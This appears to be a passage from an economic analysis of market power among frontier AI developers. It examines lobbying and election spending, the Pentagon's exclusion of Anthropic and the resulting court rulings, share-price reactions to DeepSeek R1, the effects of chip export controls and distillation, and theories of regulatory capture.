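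Share prices can also be used to value a connection, because they show what investors think a firm has lost when the connection ends. In *Sudden Deaths*, Faccio and Parsley (2007) collected 122 cases in which a serving politician died without warning, for example in a crash or from a heart attack, and tracked 8,191 listed companies with headquarters in the politicians' home towns. After adjustment for movements in the wider market, the companies lost 1.7% of their value on average, and the American companies lost an average of 4.19%.

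When a politician connected to a company died, the company's loss in value was 1.7 to 4.45 percentage points larger if the politician's responsibilities covered its line of business. Sales growth also fell afterwards, which suggests that investors were right to expect the death to hurt the company. But in over a third of the 35 countries, the average company gained value when the politician died, so connections are not valuable everywhere.

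Using location to identify connections probably understates the average loss for connected companies, because many companies in a politician's home town have no tie to that politician. If only a quarter had one and the rest lost nothing, an average loss of 1.7% would mean that connected companies lost an average of 6.8%.

Market share is a closer measure of market power than employment growth or share value. *Does Democratization Promote Competition*, a World Bank working paper on Indonesia, found that firms connected to President Suharto lost substantial market share after he resigned. Competition in manufacturing as a whole increased only modestly.

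These results may not fully apply to frontier developers, which sell mainly to private customers and in many countries. The studies suggest that connections are most valuable when officials control large purchases or oversee the firm's industry. Whether these conditions hold for AI depends on how much governments buy and how far they control releases.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Anthropic and OpenAI have both increased their federal lobbying, but Meta spends several times as much. The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Axios' July report, and those for the third quarter come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

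| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $1.6 million | $1.0 million | $7.1 million |
| April–June | Nearly $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $5.99 million |
| July–September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million | No figure |

Meta's spending also covers subjects such as privacy and children's safety online, so the figures in the table are not limited to AI policy. Nvidia reported $2.15 million in lobbying costs for the third quarter, but this is not fully comparable with the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI because Nvidia uses a different legal definition of those costs.

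The companies' lobbying spending is tiny relative to their revenue. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). That is about 0.02% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the same period.

Lobbying figures measure effort, and a company may spend more because it is losing influence. Anthropic spent more than four times as much in the first quarter as it had a year earlier. Its disclosed topics included defence procurement and supply-chain risk, the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that a declared expense does not show that a company changed a decision, and that a bill's appearance in a filing does not show whether the company supported it.

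The lobbying disclosures show which decisions matter to each company. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that in the third quarter, Anthropic lobbied on chip export controls and on a bill about who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for frontier models and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors, among other topics. Such protection could help developers warn each other about dangerous model behaviour, but they could also misuse it to coordinate commercial decisions.

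Lobbying totals also leave out much of the contact between executives and officials. On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Infobae also reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy policies, so the same government can both negotiate with a company and investigate it.

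### Election spending

Companies and their investors can also try to influence who holds office. Leading the Future, which generally opposes AI regulation, is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that it had raised over $100 million by November 2025. That is about 28 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

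The group's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who was lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. An affiliate, Build American AI, planned to spend $10 million on ads supporting a single federal law that would override state rules. Meta started two super PACs of its own, one of which pledged "tens of millions" of dollars to candidates for state office.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, part of the Public First network, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Developers and their backers have therefore paid for opposing campaigns, so it is misleading to treat all AI money in elections as one lobby.

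In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the AI policy newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterm elections, that pro-safety groups did well, and that AI decided few races. Wins are weak evidence of influence because a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Losses are also weak evidence that the spending failed, since a legislator may still drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target, and election results wouldn't show this.

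### Who supplies officials with technical information

Concern about developers' influence over information predates most current safety rules. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation, or bend it to serve itself at the public's expense. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information. The interviews show what experts worried about in 2024, but not how often each method worked.

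Companies can address officials publicly through the written comments that US agencies often invite before they act. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 AI-related requests and proposals from ten federal agencies. They removed very short submissions, duplicates and attachments such as news articles, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to find every source the comments cited.

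Companies cited less technical evidence in their comments to agencies than other commenters did, which suggests they were not overwhelming agencies with it. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society organisations 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

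Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, so a count of companies' own comments misses part of the industry's case. Organisations of all kinds commonly cited their own work. 38 commenters made 55% of these self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses.

These results are evidence against the idea that companies influence officials by overwhelming them with cited research, but they offer little evidence about the influence of private information. A developer can describe an unreleased model's behaviour in a meeting or during testing without citing anything, and officials may have no other way to learn about it. The business category also includes every kind of company that commented, so the results are not specific to frontier developers.

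Tran and colleagues also did not measure whether agencies acted on the evidence. They cite an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often refer to a comment to explain why they rejected it.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic began with unusually good access to the military. It was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, and it held a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

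The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account, in which the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and in September insisted that it be allowed "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

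Talks broke down in early 2026. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

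The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged its use of each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
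| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: set the designation aside | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The first rulings conflicted. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reports that Judge Rita Lin in California stopped the government from enforcing its designation or cutting off all federal work with the company. The appeals court refused similar relief. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military purchasing during a war.

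In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She also found that Section 3252 did not cover a company that enforced its contract terms in good faith. In her order, she called the government's record "slim". She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk notes.

The appeals court's majority read the other law more broadly. It held that Anthropic had "manipulated" how the product worked by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the law did not require a bad motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* adds that Claude had refused some tasks from government users, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably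 fear that a critical system might fail when needed. It found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not to retaliate for Anthropic's views on safety.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at hostile or deceptive conduct and that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a security threat for enforcing terms that officials disliked. National Law Review warns that the ruling could apply to ordinary commercial features, such as a supplier's ability to update its software or cut off a customer that doesn't pay.

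Outside groups also disagreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses. Industry trade associations backed Anthropic in the appeals court (TechNet, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*, 2026). Some of the industry evidently saw the designation as a threat to suppliers in general, even though competitors could gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

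On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it.

The two main rulings support different accounts of what Anthropic lost. If the Pentagon just wanted a product with fewer restrictions, a competitor that accepted its terms would win the work by offering what the customer asked for. If officials were punishing Anthropic for its opinions, competitors would gain from political favour. Only the second case could count as market power from political access, and only if the favoured company could keep the business when a better or cheaper model became available.

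### The record share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A frontier developer can therefore raise tens of billions of dollars from investors while a major government customer excludes it, which is evidence that a developer doesn't need the Pentagon's favour to succeed.

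Anthropic could afford the direct loss. Even if the whole $200 million contract had been due within six months, it would have equalled only 1.2% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. The full loss may be much higher, because contractors and other customers may also have stayed away. Adevărul reports that Anthropic itself, not a court, puts its lost business in the billions of dollars.

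The offering cannot show what Anthropic would have been worth without the dispute. The appeals court noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, but demand for Claude was growing rapidly at the same time. That growth could have raised the valuation even if the exclusion cost Anthropic billions in sales.

Faccio and Parsley's method does not help much here, because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when the Pentagon acted in March. Trading began on 19 November, and the next day Pentagon official Emil Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the shares were trading at about $88 that morning, down from the previous day's close of $97.17. But they had already fallen from $111.50 during the first day, and investors knew the Pentagon's position.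 By 4 December they were about 45% above the $83 offer price, according to Fortune.

Anthropic also kept some federal favour. Lin's rulings blocked the wider ban, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after talks collapsed. A developer with weaker private demand, or one that sold mainly to governments, might not have survived the same treatment.

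After the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, Anthropic could keep selling it to almost everyone else. The export controls of June 2026 were a different kind of threat, because the Commerce Department restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models and the company could not make up the lost sales by finding other customers for them. Access to officials probably matters far more to a developer when those officials decide whether it may sell a model than when they are only one of its customers.

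## How can the sources of market power be told apart?

To tell the sources of market power apart, economists need a case where one changes while the others stay the same. The two best-known shocks to the industry, DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 and US controls on chip exports to China, each changed several sources at once. The export controls suggest compute matters for the largest models, but they don't show how much. Share prices after R1's release are better evidence about chipmakers than about developers.

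### Why success doesn't reveal its cause

The leading developers have more chips, experienced researchers, customers and lobbyists than their smaller rivals. Each advantage helps a developer gain the others. Revenue from customers pays for chips, chips attract researchers who want to run large experiments, and a company with billions in sales can afford a lobbying office in Washington. Because these advantages occur together, several explanations of market power fit the same data equally well, which economists call an identification problem.

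Suppose every developer with 500,000 chips also employs 30 lobbyists, and every developer with 5,000 chips employs none. Profits will then rise with both chips and lobbyists, and no statistical method can show which of the two keeps rivals out, even with data on more developers that fit the same pattern. An economist would have to find a developer with many chips and no lobbyists, or see what happens when only one changes.

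Political influence can also be both a cause and an effect of market power. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that firms with market power can better afford political influence and have more reason to seek it. A large lobbying budget may therefore be a result of success. Market shares don't show where market power comes from either, since an industry can become more concentrated when its most efficient firms win customers.

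### What each source predicts

The table shows what should happen to a leading developer when only one thing changes. These predictions are inferences from how each source of market power works, not findings.

| Change | If compute protects the leader | If know-how does | If data and customers do | If political access does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals gain chips | Lead shrinks after about one training run | Lead shrinks little, because rivals use the chips less well | Rivals' models improve, but few customers move | No change |
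| Key staff join a rival | Little change | Rival catches up within a few releases | Few customers move | No change, unless those staff knew the officials |
| A strong open-weight model appears | Leader cuts prices, but owners of chips still earn money by running the new model | Leader cuts prices until it finds a new method | Prices and sales hold up | Private sales fall, but government sales hold up |
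| Leader loses access to data | Little change | Little change | Leader's models improve more slowly | No change, unless officials grant an exemption |
| A new administration takes office | No change, unless it alters chip export rules | No change | No change | Contracts and exemptions go to other firms |

Real events rarely match only one row of the table. A new administration may replace officials and rewrite export rules in the same month, changing both political access and access to compute. Researchers may leave a company because they already expect it to fall behind, so a later decline doesn't prove that the company lost its know-how. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's favour while private demand for Claude was growing fast.

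It can also be unclear when a change took effect. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and began to judge each application separately. This change, set out in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), could give Chinese rivals more chips, but only once BIS grants licences and the chips arrive. Beijing may also discourage the purchases, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip in August 2025.

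### Share prices after DeepSeek R1

An event study measures how much a company's share price moved after some news, compared with how much it would have moved anyway. A simple version is:

abnormal return = actual return − (usual sensitivity to the market × market return)

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% and the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.5%. If Nvidia's shares usually move twice as much as the index, their expected fall was 3%, and the other 14% is the abnormal return. This probably understates the effect of the DeepSeek news, which also helped pull down the index.

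DeepSeek's R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's comparable o1-preview cost $15. DeepSeek reported spending only about $5.6 million to train the underlying model, excluding earlier research. Investors at first took its cost claims as a sign that AI would need fewer chips, but later analyses questioned those claims.

The table compares this reaction with the reaction to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was priced much closer to the leading closed models. Most figures come from Taboga. The Broadcom and Marvell figures come from The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*, and the Oracle figure comes from Dataconomy (2025). All the figures are raw price changes, not abnormal returns.

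| Company | Main role in AI | After R1 (27 January 2025) | After Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% | No figure |
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1% | No figure |
| Oracle | Cloud | −13.8% | No figure |
| Microsoft | Cloud, stake in OpenAI | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | Cloud, stake in Anthropic | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alphabet (Google) | Cloud and models | −4.2% | −6.5% |
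| Meta | Models | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | Cloud and models | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| S&P 500 | For comparison | −1.5% | −1.5% |

After DeepSeek released R1, chipmakers lost far more market value than companies that build models. Investors evidently expected chips to become less valuable, but this doesn't show that developers had lost their protection from rivals. Cheaper training would lower Google's costs but also let in competitors, and these effects push its share price in opposite directions. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers with the most to lose, had no publicly traded shares.

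R1 also affected more than one source of market power. It spread DeepSeek's know-how, gave anyone a strong model to download, and suggested that training needed less compute. We can't tell from the fall in share prices which of these worried investors.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, which mainly sell models, fell the most. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models alongside many other businesses, lost about 1% each, and Xiaomi gained 3.9%. Taboga argues that distribution, infrastructure and existing customers protected these larger companies. That fits the table's prediction for data and customers, but models also make up a smaller part of these companies' value, so their shares would have fallen less in any case. Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, so a strong model was not enough on its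 own.

The preliminary paper *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) used an event study to measure how share prices responded to R1, adjusting for overall market movements, company size and valuation. From 21 to 28 January, American companies that had discussed generative AI on earnings calls gained about 1.2% relative to those that had not. AI providers and hardware suppliers lost 4.6% on average. Investors therefore seem to have expected a cheap open model to move value from sellers of AI to its users.

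Zhao checked whether other news could explain the gain. Donald Trump's inauguration was on the day of R1's release, and companies were discussing tariffs. When Zhao sorted companies by their mentions of tariffs rather than their mentions of AI, the effect disappeared. It was also absent in the six trading days before the release. The result for sellers is less useful for studying developers, because the seller group combines Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta with Apple, Tesla and every company in the computer and electronics industries.

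The measured effect also depends on the dates a study covers. Borri and colleagues list R1 twice in their calendar of AI events, on 20 January for its release and on 27 January for the market's reaction. Taboga found that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, so a study that stopped on 23 January would have missed most of the effect. But a researcher who picks the dates after seeing when prices fell is likely to find a large effect, whatever caused the fall.

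Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, weekly use of closed models from the four leading American developers grew from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026, although their share fell from 64% to 23%. These figures don't show how fast use of closed models would have grown without competition from R1 and its successors.

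### Comparing developers before and after a change

A difference-in-differences study uses a comparison group to estimate what would have happened anyway. It subtracts the change in that group from the change in the affected group over the same period.

In this invented example, a new rule stops Chinese developers from renting chips abroad. "Renters" had relied on chips rented abroad, while "owners" train on chips they have at home. The numbers are average scores on a capability index.

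| Group | Before the rule | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 140 | 143 | +3 |
| Owners | 136 | 144 | +8 |

effect of the rule = 3 − 8 = −5 points

The comparison suggests that the renters' scores would have risen five points more without the rule. Because their scores rose anyway, looking only at the renters would make the rule seem harmless.

This answer relies on an assumption called parallel trends, which means that without the rule both groups would have improved by the same amount. It also assumes that the rule didn't affect the owners and that nothing else affected the groups differently. The estimate is wrong if any of these assumptions fails:

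| What really happened | True effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 3 − 8 = −5 |
| Renters were already improving faster and would have gained 12 points | 3 − 12 = −9 |
| Renters bought up chips in China, which cost the owners 2 points | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| A block on distillation in the same year cost renters 3 points and owners 1 | 6 − 9 = −3 |

A researcher can check whether the groups were already on different trends by comparing them in earlier years. Correcting for the other two problems would require data on who bought chips and who distilled from which model. Each group would also have only two or three developers, so one failed training run could produce the whole five-point difference.

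This comparison may soon be possible in practice. A US rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November 2026, and some data centres that already rent to them need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, who expects the effects to differ because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers.

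The problems in the invented example are already appearing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers for processors, which could leave fewer for its domestic rivals. As Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder, Moonshot also turned to models from Google and Meta. If other developers didn't do the same, the crackdown will have affected them differently.

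### What US export controls show about compute

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. If compute protects the American leaders, Chinese developers should have stayed behind, and they have. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

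CAISI (2026), a US government body, found a similar gap when it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released that April, to be about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

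In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained for. This makes its estimate more credible, although CAISI is part of the department that administers the export controls.

The gap between Chinese and American models can change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third on one index in July to ninth by September. According to Tom's Hardware, the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index in late November and the best American model scored 65, though a recent change in the tests accounts for part of the difference.

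A lag alone doesn't show that the export controls worked, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without them. A steady gap of seven months could mean that the controls had no effect and Chinese developers trailed for other reasons, such as less investment. It could also mean that they would have caught up if they had been able to buy the restricted chips.

The case of Zhipu has the same weakness. The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist in January 2025, and about six months later Zhipu released GLM-4.5, a competitive model. The release shows only that the restrictions didn't stop Zhipu, which might have built a better model with more chips. An opinion article, Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, treats the release as proof that restricting chips doesn't work.

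Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared how often developers "forked" language-model projects on the website GitHub before and after major US policy events. Forking a project means copying its code to work on it oneself. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States, a difference of 0.131. The difference was largest around the export controls.

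This result suggests that Chinese developers turned to open software when chips became harder to get, but interest in AI may have been growing faster in China anyway. Jin and colleagues describe the pattern only as consistent with an effect of the policy. Forks also don't measure how good a company's models are or what it can charge.

A failed training run is more direct evidence. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek postponed a model because it could not train it on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek had already trained R1 on Nvidia chips, so a general lack of know-how probably doesn't explain the failure. Suitable hardware seems to matter even to a very efficient developer, though experience with Huawei's software may reduce the problem.

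### Smuggling, rented chips and distillation

Many Chinese developers kept their access to American compute under the export controls, although tests of the controls assume that they lost it. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found that major Chinese companies were still obtaining restricted chips, and that some trained strong models on weaker chips that the rules allowed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls may also have made supercomputer owners in China more secretive, particularly if they used smuggled chips. Anyone who assumes that these companies had few chips will credit their know-how with results that came from hidden compute.

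Rented chips cause the same error. Before November 2026, a Chinese company could use restricted Nvidia processors in a foreign data centre without importing them. The new rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere outside the United States provides a Chinese company with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Comparisons from before that date measure the effect of export controls that had this large gap, and that effect is probably smaller than the effect of losing access to the chips.

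Distillation lets a follower benefit from the leader's compute without having any of its chips. The Business Times reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and says it came from changes to the model's design.

How a model performs on long tasks may help to separate distillation from other ways of catching up. Taboga points out that a model trained to imitate another hasn't learned to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a probability ε of departing from its teacher's path at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is:

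1 − (1 − ε)^T

An event with a 1% chance of happening at each step has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in 10 steps and a 63% chance in 100. A developer that caught up mainly through distillation should therefore trail further behind on long tasks than on short ones. In tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did relatively worse in a long simulated attack than on short cyber tasks, which fits this pattern. However, a shortage of chips for trial-and-error training could also produce it.

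The timing of delays is another way to tell the two apart. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told VOA that blocking distillation should soon slow updates to existing models, which rely on training data from stronger ones. Losing rented chips should mainly delay new flagship models, which need large initial training runs.

Early reports point to both distillation and compute. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because of safeguards against distillation, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas capacity, and thinks chips available in China could not fill the gap. If the interval does grow after such a loss, while Moonshot can still distil from other models, that will be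 stronger evidence for the importance of compute than the earlier controls provide.

### Modelling customers' choices

Neither event studies nor difference-in-differences can easily show what would happen if customers were free to switch at no cost. A structural demand model can estimate this by describing customers' choices with an equation, such as:

appeal of a model = value of its quality − weight × price + bonus if the customer already uses it

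An economist finds the values that best reproduce customers' actual choices, then changes one term and recalculates the choices. In a common version of this method, the share of customers who choose model A over model B is e^d / (1 + e^d), where d is how much more appealing A is than B.

Suppose d is 1.5 among A's current customers, and 1.0 of that is the bonus for already using A. The formula predicts that 82% will stay. Without the bonus, d is 0.5 and the prediction falls to 62%. Switching costs therefore keep 20% of A's customers from leaving.

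The answer is reliable only if the equation is, and Lisk's elasticity estimate changed a lot with one assumption about market size. The bonus is also hard to interpret, since customers may stay with Claude because switching is difficult or expensive, or because they like it more than one would expect from the model's quality scores.

Events that force customers to switch developers can help separate these explanations. The export controls of June 2026 temporarily took two of Anthropic's models offline. Customers who returned as soon as they could probably valued those models enough to switch a second time. Those who stayed with a replacement may have kept using Anthropic's models before the interruption only because switching was difficult or expensive. Testing this would require records of individual customers' use before, during and after the interruption, which developers and cloud companies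 hold.

### The missing data and who could obtain them

Most of the data that would separate the sources exist, but companies and agencies keep them private.

| Missing data | What they would help to separate | What is public | Who could compel disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and exit terms in large contracts | Switching costs from better quality | List prices and some terms in share listing documents | FTC; courts in competition cases; congressional committees |
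| Each developer's compute, including rented chips, and how it uses them | Compute from know-how | Outside estimates and some spending totals | FTC; BIS, through licences for chips and data centres |
| Officials' meetings with companies, and the decisions that followed | Political access from a better product | Lobbying totals and topics | Congressional committees; courts; public-records requests, with exemptions |

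The FTC could demand contract prices under the powers it used to study the cloud companies' partnerships with developers. Share listing rules require less disclosure, since they apply only to publicly traded companies and usually let them withhold sensitive terms.

BIS is collecting more information about compute. Its January 2026 rule requires companies applying to export certain chips to China to list remote users in China and several other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters are expected under the November rule to keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control those customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says American companies receiving advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand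 or Brazil must report monthly.

These records could show which Chinese developers lost rented capacity and when. They would not cover smuggled or Chinese-made chips, and US agencies have little power to demand records from companies in China. BIS collects the information to enforce export rules and has no duty to publish it. Researchers could still use it if BIS released totals by developer after a delay, or let them analyse the records under confidentiality rules.

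## What does economic theory predict about a firm's response to safety rules?

A company that cares only about profit should support a safety rule that hurts its rivals more than itself, or one that stops a race that makes every company worse off. It should oppose a rule that binds it alone or weakens whatever protects it from competitors. Competition can raise or lower spending on safety, depending mainly on whether safety work slows a developer down and who pays for accidents.

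### Why an industry might want regulation

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argues that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Governments can compel people and companies to act, which no company can do by itself. An industry may use this power to get subsidies, keep out new firms, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

An industry often gains more from keeping out new firms than from a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners sought limits on imported oil. The limits cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, but the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to share it with newcomers.

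Rules that benefit a company at the public's expense can survive in a democracy because their costs are spread across many voters. If a rule costs each voter $5 a year, few voters will spend an evening learning about it, but a company that stands to gain $50 million from it will hire lobbyists and support friendly candidates.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from railways. States set higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried freight farther and so competed less with trucks, and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the differences in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Road quality is a legitimate public concern, so interest groups do not explain the whole pattern.

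His theory includes several limits on what an industry can get:

- **Small firms often do better in politics than in the market.** The smallest refiners could import oil equal to 11.4% of their daily use, and the largest only 3.8%.
- **Official procedures cost money.** One study put the price of natural gas 5–6% higher where federal reviews applied.
- **Outsiders gain influence.** Railways had trouble closing unprofitable lines, for example, because other groups could object.
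- **Organised opponents can delay or block a rule.** States with more livestock relative to their rural population were slower to license vets, probably because farmers did not want to pay higher fees.

Stigler's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. In his study of when states began to license 11 occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the study's weaknesses. Economist Sam Peltzman later proposed a more moderate theory, in which regulators balance several groups and none gets everything it wants. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) explains that Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety and still burden small firms more than large ones.

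People often call Stigler's theory "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he did not use the phrase in the article. The theory helps identify who has a reason to want a rule, but it cannot show that they caused the rule or that the public loses from it.

### How a costly rule can raise a firm's profit

A company can gain from a rule that increases its own costs if the rule increases its rivals' costs by more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when this happens, using a model with one large leader and many small rivals. When their costs rise, the rivals sell less or charge more, which lets the leader raise its price or win customers.

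The leader can profit even if its rivals stay in business. This makes the strategy cheaper than a price war, in which a large company loses money on every sale while it waits for rivals to give up. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a compulsory product standard that excludes rivals but costs the leader almost nothing because its product already complies.

The leader gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost. When the leader's output stays the same, their model implies:

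price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost / [1 + E / ((1 − s) × R)]

Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more unit. E is the elasticity of demand in the whole market, s is the leader's market share, and R is the percentage by which rivals increase output when the price rises by 1%. If E is 1, the leader has half the market and R is 2, the denominator of the fraction is 2. A rule that adds $1.00 to rivals' cost per million tokens then lets the leader charge $0.50 more, so the leader profits if its own average cost rises by less than that.

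The leader gains nothing if customers abandon the whole market at the slightest price increase. An AI developer could face a similar problem if its customers can switch to a foreign open-weight model that the rule does not cover. The economic model also fits frontier AI imperfectly because several large developers compete. If one of them lobbies for a rule that weakens smaller firms, the others share the benefit without paying for the lobbying.

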